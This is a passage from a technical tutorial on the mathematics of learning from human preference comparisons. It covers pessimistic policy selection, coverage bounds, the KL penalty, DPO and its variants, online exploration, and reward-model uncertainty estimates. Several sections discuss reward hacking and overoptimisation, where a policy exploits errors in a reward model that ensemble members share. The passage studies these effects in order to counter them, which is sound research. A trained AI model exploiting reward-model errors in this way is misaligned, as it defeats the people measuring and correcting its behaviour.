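The penalty applies to the policy's average features, so it can be much smaller than the average of the penalties for single responses. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a policy answers one with features (1, 3) and the other with (1, −3). Its average features are (1, 0), so brevity, whose weight is poorly known, cancels out. With the ellipse from the running example, the policy's reward is uncertain by ±0.55, while the reward of each response alone is uncertain by ±4.8. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a similar saving in problems with many steps, where the data only have to cover one direction, the policy's mean features. Penalizing the average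 makes the best policy harder to compute, because the best response to one prompt depends on the responses to all the others. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound for each prompt separately is simpler and still safe, but more cautious.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let J(π) = θ*·(φ̄(π) − v) be the policy's true expected reward relative to the reference, let π* be the best policy, and let π̂ be the policy the algorithm returns. Subtracting v lowers every policy's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the loss, which splits into three parts:

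J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest lower bound. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, the third is also at most zero, because L(π̂) really is a lower bound. Only the first bracket remains. The true reward of π* is at most radius × width above its estimate, and L(π*) is exactly radius × width below it, where the width is ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_M⁻¹. So

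loss ≤ 2 · radius · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_M⁻¹

With the finite-data ellipsoid described earlier, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the radius is of order √(d/n)/γ. If V is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, λ can shrink in proportion to 1/n, which increases the radius by only a constant factor.

The same steps with estimates in place of lower bounds show where greedy choice goes wrong. Its loss is at most radius × (width of the best policy + width of the chosen policy), and nothing keeps the second width small. In the example with four responses, a₂ has a width of √n, which cancels the 1/√n in the radius. The width of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), or almost exactly 1. (The paper prints it without the square root.)

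### Coverage

The term ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_M⁻¹, known as a concentrability coefficient, is smaller when the comparisons cover the best policy better. Suppose the best policy differs from the reference by one point in a single feature, and a share p of the comparisons tested that feature by one point each. The term is then 1/√p and the loss is of order √(d/(pn)), as if only the pn relevant comparisons counted. In the running example, with v = 0, the term is 1.05 for response A and 5.0 for response B, so the guarantee is almost five times weaker if B is the best response.

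This width depends only on which pairs the raters compared, so a team can calculate it for any policy before seeing the results. The team can't know in advance which policy is best, but the proof doesn't require π* to be the best, so the same bound applies to the shortfall against any other policy. If the best policy has poor coverage, the algorithm still does nearly as well as the best of the policies with good coverage.

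No method can improve much on this rate. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the coverage term can be as large as Λ, every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. Their construction uses d/3 prompts, each with one well-tested response and another that appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of that prompt's comparisons. Which response is better depends on the reward of the rarely compared one. If the two rewards differ by about as much as the error in estimating that reward, any method picks the wrong response for a constant fraction of prompts.

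The upper and lower bounds match in d, n and coverage, but only the upper bound depends on γ. The curvature-weighted sets described earlier are the natural way to address this mismatch, since the three-bracket proof works with any valid confidence set.

Coverage also limits what a team can do with someone else's data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from a fixed set of preferences. If a different language model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is that of its responses.

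All of this assumes that a reward function exists. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that if preferences can be arbitrary, including circular ones, good coverage of a single good policy is no longer enough. The learner would also need data on rival responses to be sure that none of them beats a given response.

### The reference vector

Comparisons only give information about differences in reward, so they may leave parts of a response's features untested. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, one prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight, however many comparisons are made. With v = 0, the widths of both responses grow without limit as λ shrinks, and the guarantee becomes useless. Subtracting v = (1, 0) from the features instead gives (0, 1) and (0, 0), and neither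 width exceeds 1.

The choice of v can affect the decision as well as the guarantee. If λ is 0.0001 and v is zero, the widths of the two responses are 100.005 and 100. The penalties are then almost identical, so the learner is effectively greedy, even though the second weight may be uncertain. With v = (1, 0), the widths are 1 and 0, and the penalty again reflects the uncertainty in the second weight.

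Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, so that as many responses as possible are close to it in well-tested directions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the vector with a reference distribution over responses, which also works for nonlinear rewards. Coverage then compares the error in the reward gap between the target policy and the reference with the typical error on the pairs in the data. For linear rewards, this recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors.

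### The running example

For the running example, the large-sample ellipse is precise enough, with H in place of M and a radius of 2.45. With v = 0, the lower bounds are those already calculated, 0.44 for A and −1.28 for B. Pessimistic choice therefore selects A, whereas greedy choice would select B. Pessimistic choice also selects A with the wider likelihood set of Clerico and colleagues.

If the raters had made 200 brevity comparisons instead of ten, and had still preferred the briefer response 60% of the time, the estimates would stay the same, but the brevity entry of H would rise from 2.4 to 48. The uncertainty in B's reward would shrink to ±0.60, which would raise the reward's lower bound to 0.51, and the algorithm would pick B. At this win rate, the algorithm switches to B at about 155 brevity comparisons.

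If v is instead A's feature vector, the algorithm keeps A. A's lower bound is then zero, since A can't be better or worse than itself. B's advantage over A is 0.11 ± 0.60, so its lower bound is −0.49.

| Brevity comparisons | Reference v | Lower bound, A | Lower bound, B | Lower bound, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.44 | −1.28 | 0 | A |
| 200 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0 | B |
| 200 | features of A | 0 | −0.49 | −1.55 | A |
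| 200 | features of B | −0.71 | 0 | −1.70 | B |

The rows disagree because v acts as a baseline. Response C has the features (0, 0), so v = 0 ranks responses by how much they are sure to gain over C. With 200 brevity comparisons, B is sure to gain 0.51 and A only 0.44. But when A is the baseline, B has to be sure to beat A, and it isn't. More brevity comparisons alone would never change this, because uncertainty about completeness would still leave B's advantage over A at 0.11 ± 0.28.

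The dependence on v is a weakness if nobody has a reason for choosing one baseline over another. It is less of a problem if the assistant already has a policy in use, because the team can take that policy as the baseline. The team then changes the policy only when the data show an improvement, which is often what a careful team wants.

Another cautious rule doesn't need v. For each policy, the learner finds the largest loss that the confidence set allows, then chooses the policy for which this is smallest. Since a loss is a difference between two policies, the baseline cancels. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that this rule and the pessimistic one can disagree, and they do in the running example. With ten brevity comparisons, choosing A could lose up to 2.50 and choosing B up to 2.28, so the rule selects B. Choosing B 52% of the time and A the rest limits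 the expected loss to 1.19. The data hardly justify more confidence in B than this near-even split implies.

### Setting the radius

The guarantee needs a radius large enough for the ellipsoid to contain θ*, but the proven radius includes an unknown constant. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds the same trade-off when a reward is learned from numerical scores. Greedy choice requires data that cover all policies, while pessimistic choice requires coverage of only the best one but also an error bound known in advance. A team could tune the radius by testing the resulting policies on users, but that would require collecting new data, which a fixed dataset is meant to avoid.

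The effect of a wrong radius depends on the baseline. In the running example with ten brevity comparisons and v = 0, the algorithm chooses A for any radius between 0.15 and 4.4. The proven ellipsoid of Lee, Yun and Jun has a radius of about 15.5 here, which is so large that even A's lower bound is negative. The algorithm therefore chooses C, despite the strong evidence that raters value completeness. With A as the baseline, the algorithm chooses A for any radius above 0.11.

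*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method for problems with many steps. The method, called relative pessimism, uses the policy that collected the data as the baseline. The lower bound on a policy's improvement over the baseline is zero for the baseline itself, so the highest lower bound can't be negative. Cheng, Xie and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently rich class of value functions, the learned policy is never worse than the baseline, whatever the degree of pessimism. In one of their simulated control tasks, the learned policy beat the baseline over a thousandfold range of the setting that controls pessimism. Ordinary pessimism, which has no baseline, did so only in a narrow range.

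Language-model training with a KL penalty may not need a confidence radius. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that greedy estimates are sufficient with this penalty, even when the data cover only the best policy.

### What pessimism overlooks

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) acknowledges that pessimism makes overestimates rarer but underestimates more common. A pessimistic policy therefore avoids whatever the data cover poorly, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it does so even where the true value might be high. If none of the responses in the dataset use a certain style, the learned policy probably won't use it either, even if people would have liked it.

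Changing one number in the example with four responses shows how large the loss from pessimism can be. If the first weight is +1 instead of −1, a₁ has a reward of 1.1 and is the best response. The better response now wins the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ 73% of the time, and when it does, greedy choice picks a₁ or a₂. The expected loss of greedy choice is again about 0.27 when n is large. One comparison is still too little evidence for the pessimistic learner, so it chooses a₄ and has a loss of 1, however large n becomes. This is consistent with the theorem because the coverage term for a₁ is about √n.

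Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this symmetry is general, at least for bandits with numerical rewards and a fixed number of observations of each arm. The greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, which depends on the number of observations of the least-observed arm. They also prove that no rule can be close to the best on every problem. For example, if the data cover only bad arms, the optimistic rule picks a good arm while the pessimistic rule picks a bad one.

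Pessimism has an advantage because the data that suit it are more common. It needs many observations of at least one good arm, whereas optimism needs many observations of every arm worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues calculate how often each rule has the better loss bound when the well-observed arms are chosen at random. With three well-observed arms out of ten, pessimism has the better bound at least 99% of the time, but with one out of two, the proven minimum is only 50%. In their simulations with 100 arms, each rule did better on the kind of data that suited it.

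The selection bias in real datasets probably helps. Most of the responses that InstructGPT's raters compared came from models already trained to imitate good answers, so the data are likely to cover at least some good policies. The argument is weaker when a team wants a policy much better than anything in its data, because the most promising responses then have the worst coverage.

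## From the bandit model to fine-tuning a language model

A pessimistic learner uses a confidence set to avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain. Teams that fine-tune language models rarely compute a confidence set and instead rely on a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, which keeps the new policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the supervised model.

### The penalised objective and its best policy

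For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a)·r(a) − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

and both sums run over all responses a. The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the likelihood threshold that shared its letter, and many papers write 1/β as η.) Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT.

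To find the best policy, define

π_r(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(a) = β·log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z

If we substitute this for r(a) in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β · KL(π‖π_r)

The KL divergence between two policies is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so π_r is the unique best policy. The objective value of any other policy π is lower by exactly β·KL(π‖π_r).

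In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often. With the estimated rewards of 0.99, 1.11 and 0, the best policies are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 75% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 99.998% | 0% |

A weak penalty therefore brings back greedy choice, and at β = 0.01 the assistant gives B almost every time.

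### From the objective to DPO

The formula for r(a) also works in reverse. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the best policy for the reward β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), plus any constant for the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this fact to fit a policy straight to the comparisons. The term β·log Z is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it drops out of their reward gap. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the DPO loss:

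loss(π) = − Σ log σ( β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) )

with one term per comparison. Training needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning step. A small β makes the policy move a long way to express a modest preference. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% win rate, requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

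### The exact link to the linear model

Suppose the policy is log-linear, which means that its probabilities are proportional to exp(w·φ(a)) for some weights w, and suppose the reference policy has the same form with weights w_ref. Then

log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) = (w − w_ref)·φ(a) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels within each pair. With x again standing for the difference between the two feature vectors, the predicted chance that the first response wins is

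σ( β(w − w_ref)·x )

This is the linear Bradley–Terry model with θ = β(w − w_ref). DPO is then ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, and its fitted policy has the weights w_ref + θ̂/β. Fitting the reward first and then maximising the penalised objective gives the same weights, because multiplying π_ref by exp(θ̂·φ/β) adds θ̂/β to w_ref. This equivalence holds if both methods use the same data, features and β, all the optimisation problems are solved exactly, and neither method restricts the length of the weight vector.

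The confidence set also carries over to the policy, after dividing by β. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO learns the weights (9.9, 4.1) in the running example. The reward gap between B and A was 0.11 ± 2.39, so the log-odds of B over A are 1.1 ± 23.9. DPO assigns 75% to B, but this figure does not show that the same 110 comparisons are consistent with both a policy that nearly always gives B and one that nearly always gives A.

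If the reference policy is not log-linear in φ, its log-probabilities enter the regression as a known offset. The loss is still convex in w, but the rewards it can represent are no longer linear in φ. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) includes this offset in the loss but omits a factor of β from it.

### What breaks in a real language model

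Once training changes φ, the old and new policies use different features, so no fixed x describes a pair. As with InstructGPT's reward model, convexity is no longer guaranteed, and the Hessian no longer yields a valid confidence set. The two routes can also produce different policies, because a reward network and a policy network with different features generalise differently from the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues point out that when policies aren't log-linear, the DPO loss may lack the smoothness their proofs need. The derivation of DPO still holds because it doesn't assume linearity.

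Freezing the features of a language model and training only its final layer would not restore the exact link. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability has its own normalising term, which depends on the text so far. Once two answers diverge, those terms differ and no longer cancel.

### Learning the reward first or fitting the policy directly

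Nika and colleagues compare the routes when the reward has d_R features and the policy has d_P. They assume finite sets of prompts and responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact optimisation. After n comparisons, and leaving out coverage and logarithms, the loss from estimation error is of order

- √(d_R/n) if the team learns the reward first
- d_P/(βn) if the team uses DPO

In both routes, the penalty itself also adds to the loss, because it keeps the policy from reaching the highest reward even with perfect information. A team that has a reward model can avoid this loss by setting β to zero, but a team using DPO can't, because DPO's bound grows without limit as β shrinks. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a loss of order √(d_P/n).

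The comparison depends on the number of features. DPO's guarantee requires policy features that can express every linear reward, so d_P is usually at least as large as d_R. With 10,000 comparisons, the rate is about 0.03 for 10 reward features and 0.32 for 1,000 policy features. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to matter most in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

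When the features are the same, the bounds still differ, and Nika and colleagues conclude that reward learning works better on small datasets and DPO on large ones. That conclusion is doubtful when both methods use the same β, because they then return the same policy. Both bounds apply to that policy, so the smaller one holds for either method. The smaller bound is d/(βn) when the penalty is strong and √(d/n) when it is weak.

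Suppose next that the true reward is not linear and the best linear approximation is wrong by up to ε. Learning the reward first then adds up to 2ε to the bound on the loss, however many comparisons are collected. For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace this with a term of order β·KL(best log-linear policy‖best policy) when that term is smaller, and they argue that it vanishes if β shrinks as the data grow. This requires the KL divergence to stay bounded. But β times that divergence is exactly what the best log-linear policy loses on the penalised objective. If no log-linear policy can pick the right responses, this loss does not vanish as β shrinks, so the divergence grows like 1/β. DPO therefore avoids the error only if its policy class can represent what the reward class could not.

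Learning the reward has the advantage in the opposite case, where the reward model is right but the policy class is too small. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy in the class, judging each policy on the responses it would give. DPO instead picks the policy whose implied choices best match the pairs in the dataset, which may be pairs that the final policy would never produce.

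### How far the penalty does the work of pessimism

The KL penalty resembles pessimism if the raters compared responses drawn from π_ref. The data then include few of the responses that π_ref rarely produces, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving to them. Yet teams still see overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

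The penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of rarity. If the policy always gives a response that π_ref gives with probability p, the penalty is β·log(1/p). At β = 0.02, the penalty for a one-in-a-million response is 0.28. If the reward model overrates that response by more than 0.28 compared with the alternatives, the penalty will not stop the policy from adopting it, even though the raters have probably never seen it.

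*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which tracks uncertainty more closely than the KL divergence does. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, where C is the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over the responses that π gives. C equals 1 for the reference policy and a million for a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response.

To see why C is the right quantity, let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated rewards on responses from π_ref, after subtracting the average error, which comparisons can't reveal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated advantage of π over π_ref is at most ε√C. For any positive β,

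ε√C ≤ (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting (β/2)·C from the estimated reward gives a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Maximising this bound is a pessimistic way to choose a policy, like pessimistic maximum likelihood, but it doesn't require a confidence set.

The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(a)/π_ref(a). The two terms come from combining the chi-squared and KL penalties, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model overrates it by 1 compared with all the others. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 69% with the KL penalty alone and to about 0.09% with χPO.

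Like other pessimistic methods, χPO needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared against, rather than every policy. Adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards imitation of the reference policy does not generally give the same guarantee. The known guarantees for that method require a convexity condition that language models don't satisfy. χPO also shares the usual drawback of pessimistic methods, which is that they suppress excellent but rare responses.

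This is consistent with the proof by Wu and colleagues that greedy estimates suffice under a KL penalty, because the two results use different measures of loss. Wu and colleagues measure loss on the penalised objective, where staying near π_ref offsets lost reward. Their bound also contains the factor exp(2/β). With rewards between 0 and 1, they require about 120 comparisons at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1, before multiplying by the terms for coverage, accuracy and the size of the reward class. The KL penalty can therefore replace pessimism when it is strong, but the theorem offers no practical assurance at the values of β that InstructGPT used.

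### Exploring during training

A team that can collect more comparisons can train the model, ask raters to compare its new answers, and train again. Online DPO does this by drawing both responses from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail even with only two possible responses. If π_ref rarely gives the better one, there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum until the number of rounds exceeds ½·exp(1/(8β)). That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The bound is exponential because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as a response gets rarer under π_ref. At β = 0.01, the penalty for switching to a response that π_ref gives once in 270,000 answers is only 0.125. Such a response can easily be worth adopting, but the learner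 has to sample it first.

Xiong and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a proven guarantee for the penalised problem and called it iterative preference learning. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm draws the first response from the greedy policy and the second from a policy chosen to make the reward gap between the two as uncertain as possible. With a linear reward in d features, it needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to reach a loss of ε. The second policy is hard to find when the policies are language models.

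Xie and colleagues avoid that search with XPO, which draws the second response from π_ref and adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(second response)

Training minimises the loss, so this term pushes probability away from responses that the reference policy already gives. It is a form of optimism. Averaging the earlier formula for r(a) over responses from π_ref gives

β·log Z − (average reward of π_ref) = −β · (average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) under π_ref)

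The left side is the most that training could gain over the reference policy if the reward were r. Lowering log π on the reference responses therefore favours reward functions under which training could gain more. XPO's guarantee doesn't depend on good coverage by the initial model, and in a first experiment XPO matched other versions of DPO with fewer comparisons.

Li and Yan object that methods of this kind can make the wrong comparisons. One method they criticize is VPO, by Cen and colleagues, which is optimistic about rewards relative to a fixed baseline policy but draws both responses from the current policy. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0, and the baseline usually gives the good one. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the learner can't rule out that both are much better than the good one. It keeps comparing them with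 each other, which reveals nothing about the response it hasn't tried. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least ½ in every later round until about round ½·exp(R/β), where R is the largest reward the learner considers possible. When R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Drawing the second response from π_ref, as XPO does, leads to saturation. Suppose π_ref nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and two rare responses have rewards R and R − 2. Both rare responses beat the common one almost every time, so the raters' choices barely help distinguish the two. Li and Yan prove that if the good responses are rare enough, a method with this sampling rule can keep losing at least 0.01 per round for up to ½·exp(R) rounds, though they prove this only with probability 1/64.

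Their own scheme compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the current policy. As both policies improve, more of the comparisons are between good responses, which is also how SI-CDB avoids saturation. The regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factor. The exponent is about 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 0.67 at β = 1. However, the proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. A language model has too many possible responses for the bound to be directly useful, so the result is better evidence for the sampling rule than for any particular rate.

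Thompson sampling is a randomized alternative to optimism. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies it for rewards that need not be linear. In the log-linear case, each draw of θ gives a policy with weights w_ref + θ/β.

### Why a strong penalty reduces the need to explore

With a KL penalty in the objective, regret can grow like log T, whereas without one no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave an early result for a two-stage method that fits a reward to one batch of comparisons, collects a second batch with the resulting policy and fits again. The number of comparisons it needs grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but only under a strong condition on coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement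 Learning*, used optimism to remove that condition for numerical rewards. Wu and colleagues then showed that a greedy policy can achieve logarithmic regret when learning from comparisons.

Part of the explanation is that the best policy is random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times as often as π_ref does. At β = 1, even a response that the learner badly underrates appears at least 37% as often as under π_ref, so the learner keeps collecting evidence about it without deliberate exploration. At β = 0.1, the minimum is about 1/22,000 of the frequency under π_ref.

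The penalty also keeps the loss from small reward errors low. A policy based on estimated rewards loses β·KL(π‖π_r), where π_r is now the best policy for the true rewards. For small errors, this is close to the variance of the reward error divided by 2β, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. In the running example with β = 1, suppose the true weights are 1 and −0.5. The policy based on the estimates then loses 0.20. If the error in each estimated weight were half as large, the policy would lose 0.04.

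Regret grows more slowly when the errors are squared. Errors that shrink like 1/√t add up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, but their squares add up to about 10. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, gives a squared error in their model, which also allows circular preferences. However, their regret bounds require the available responses to cover all the feature directions.

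Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, combine the two effects in a short proof for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over responses from a policy of the same exponential form as π_r.
2. The squared errors of the current estimate, added up over all the policies used so far, stay below a logarithmic term. No two of these policies differ by more than a factor of exp(2/β) on any response, so the mean squared error in round t is at most of order exp(2/β)/t.
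3. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

The regret is therefore of order (1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T, multiplied by a term for the size of the reward class. The rate is the same for comparisons as for numerical rewards. The bound doesn't contain the eluder dimension, which measures how often functions that agree on past data can still disagree on a new input, and is roughly d·log T for linear rewards with d features. The corresponding bound for an optimistic algorithm does contain it, but has no exponential factor. For linear rewards, greedy sampling has the better bound only when exp(2/β) is below about d. With 4,096 features, this requires β above about 0.24, more than ten times the values cited for InstructGPT.

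Simulations are consistent with this, though they are small. Wang and colleagues ran greedy and optimistic algorithms for 5,000 rounds with three contexts, three responses and numerical rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but optimism had lower regret once the penalty was weak enough. Wu and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical rewards, with β = 1, and found that the two performed almost equally, with greedy sampling slightly worse.

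In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how the best achievable regret over T rounds depends on the KL penalty weight β, for a plain bandit with K arms and numerical rewards. When β is above √(K/T), the regret is between (K/β)·log T and (K/β)·log² T, up to smaller factors. Below that threshold, it is about √(KT), the same as without the penalty. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.03.

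Users may not notice the improvement from √T to log T. The greedy algorithm for comparisons always draws the second response from π_ref, and the regret doesn't count that response. If the reference policy's answers are worse by a fixed amount, counting them would make the regret grow in proportion to T. Ji and colleagues add that low regret on the penalised objective doesn't imply low regret in the ordinary sense. In the running example with β = 1, a learner that knew the rewards exactly would have no penalised regret, but would still give C 15% of the time and lose 0.21 of reward per round compared with always giving B.

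Whether this loss matters depends on why the team added the penalty. If the reference model has qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as fluent prose or a range of styles, staying close to it is part of the goal, and penalised regret is the right measure. If the penalty is only there to guard against errors in the reward model, the team still wants the highest true reward and has to explore to find it.

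## Measuring uncertainty in a language model's reward model

A weak KL penalty does little to stop a policy from adopting a response that the reward model overrates. A confidence set could flag such a response, but the sets described earlier need fixed features, which a neural reward model doesn't have. Nobody knows how to compute a useful set that contains the right values of its billions of weights with a stated probability. Developers use substitutes that either treat most of the network as known or train several versions of it and measure how much they disagree.

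### An ellipsoid on the last layer

The cheapest substitute treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The reward is then linear in the last-layer embedding φ, so the ellipsoid from the linear theory applies. For two responses whose embeddings differ by x, the uncertainty in the reward gap is

radius · √(xᵀ(Λ + λI)⁻¹x)

where Λ again sums x xᵀ over the training comparisons. If the embedding has 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 17 million, and the developer has to invert it only once. Each new pair then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the network needs to produce the embeddings.

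The Laplace approximation has the same form but uses the Hessian, which multiplies each comparison's term by the slope σ′. The slopes change whenever the weights do, so a system that keeps learning has to recompute the whole sum. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, leaves the slopes out for this reason. Since σ′ is at most ¼, this makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of at least two in well-tested directions. *RewardUQ* extends its intervals by half of this reduced standard deviation on either side, so in those directions they reach at most a quarter of a Laplace standard deviation from the center. These intervals can be used to rank responses by uncertainty, but they are much too narrow to serve as 95% intervals.

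Both versions miss uncertainty in the features. If a correct proof and a similar-looking wrong one have the same embedding, both get the same narrow interval. Evidence from robotics suggests this omission can matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that two separately trained control models gave much better calibrated uncertainty estimates than a simplified last-layer Laplace approximation.

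### Ensembles of small heads

An ensemble replaces the formula with repeated training. The developer attaches K small networks, called heads, to the same frozen embedding and trains each from different random starting weights. The reward estimate is the average r̄ of the heads' outputs, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. For a 4,096-entry embedding, the heads have about 11 million weights in total, and the large network still runs only once per answer.

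Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards, so two heads could predict the same reward gaps but scores that differ by 10, a standard deviation of about 7. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a penalty that pulls the rewards in each pair towards zero. It also penalises large changes from each head's starting weights, which preserves disagreement where data are scarce.

Banerjee and colleagues trained ten linear reward heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model. Training the shared model took 51 hours, and training the heads took another 7. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer was typically about 4 and reached 14 on some answers. The heads also disagreed about the difference in reward between answers, so the variance can't be explained by each head adding a different constant to its scores. Because the heads are linear, their loss is convex, and with enough training on the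 same data they would normally all reach the same weights. So their disagreement depends on their starting weights and on when training stopped, which was after half a pass through the data. The disagreement fades most slowly in directions that the comparisons rarely test, so it is still informative, but its size has no clear statistical meaning.

Bootstrapping trains each reward model in an ensemble on a different random resample of the comparisons, so the models' disagreement reflects sampling error. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does this with three complete reward models of 1.7 billion parameters each.

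### Ensembles of adapters

Heads that share a frozen embedding all use the same features, so differences between their predictions can't reflect uncertainty about those features. Training a separate adapter with each head lets the features differ somewhat, with fewer weights to train than in several full models. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 weights instead of 17 million.

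*RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear head, and calculates the mean and standard deviation as before. Most of the extra computation comes after training, because every answer must pass through the network eight times. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which adapter ensembles were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. However, all the adapters start from one pretrained model, so they can share its errors.

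*RewardUQ* also tests Monte Carlo dropout, which gets an ensemble from a single model. The method randomly switches off some entries of a DPO-trained policy's embedding, computes the reward that the policy implies, and repeats this 20 times. Its weakness is that the spread of these rewards does not account for the number of comparisons, as a linear model shows. With a dropout rate of 10%, response A in the running example gets a standard deviation of 0.33 and response B gets 0.26. A therefore appears more uncertain, although B depends mostly on brevity, which raters tested a tenth as often as completeness. Ten times as many comparisons with the same win rates would leave both figures unchanged.

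### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u_k. If these are independent, the average of K members has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/K

while the expected disagreement depends only on Var(u). Suppose ten members each have an error variance of 1, half of it shared. The average then has a variance of 0.55, as if there were only 1.8 independent members, and adding more members can never raise this number above 2. The disagreement would look the same if the shared part were a hundred times larger.

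The scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member shares. If every member gives confident-sounding answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if sounding confident really made answers better by a point. Optimisation then makes the error worse by favouring answers whose scores are too high. Under a bound on the tails of the errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the highest-scoring of N answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log N) on average, leaving aside any offset common to the whole prompt. Here v is essentially the variance of the average error. With v = 0.55, this limit is 1.7 for 16 answers and 3.1 for 8,192.

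*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking, but averaging can't remove an error they all share. Models from different families may still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgement of four evaluators from four families. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the evaluators' average score kept rising.

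### How the methods compare

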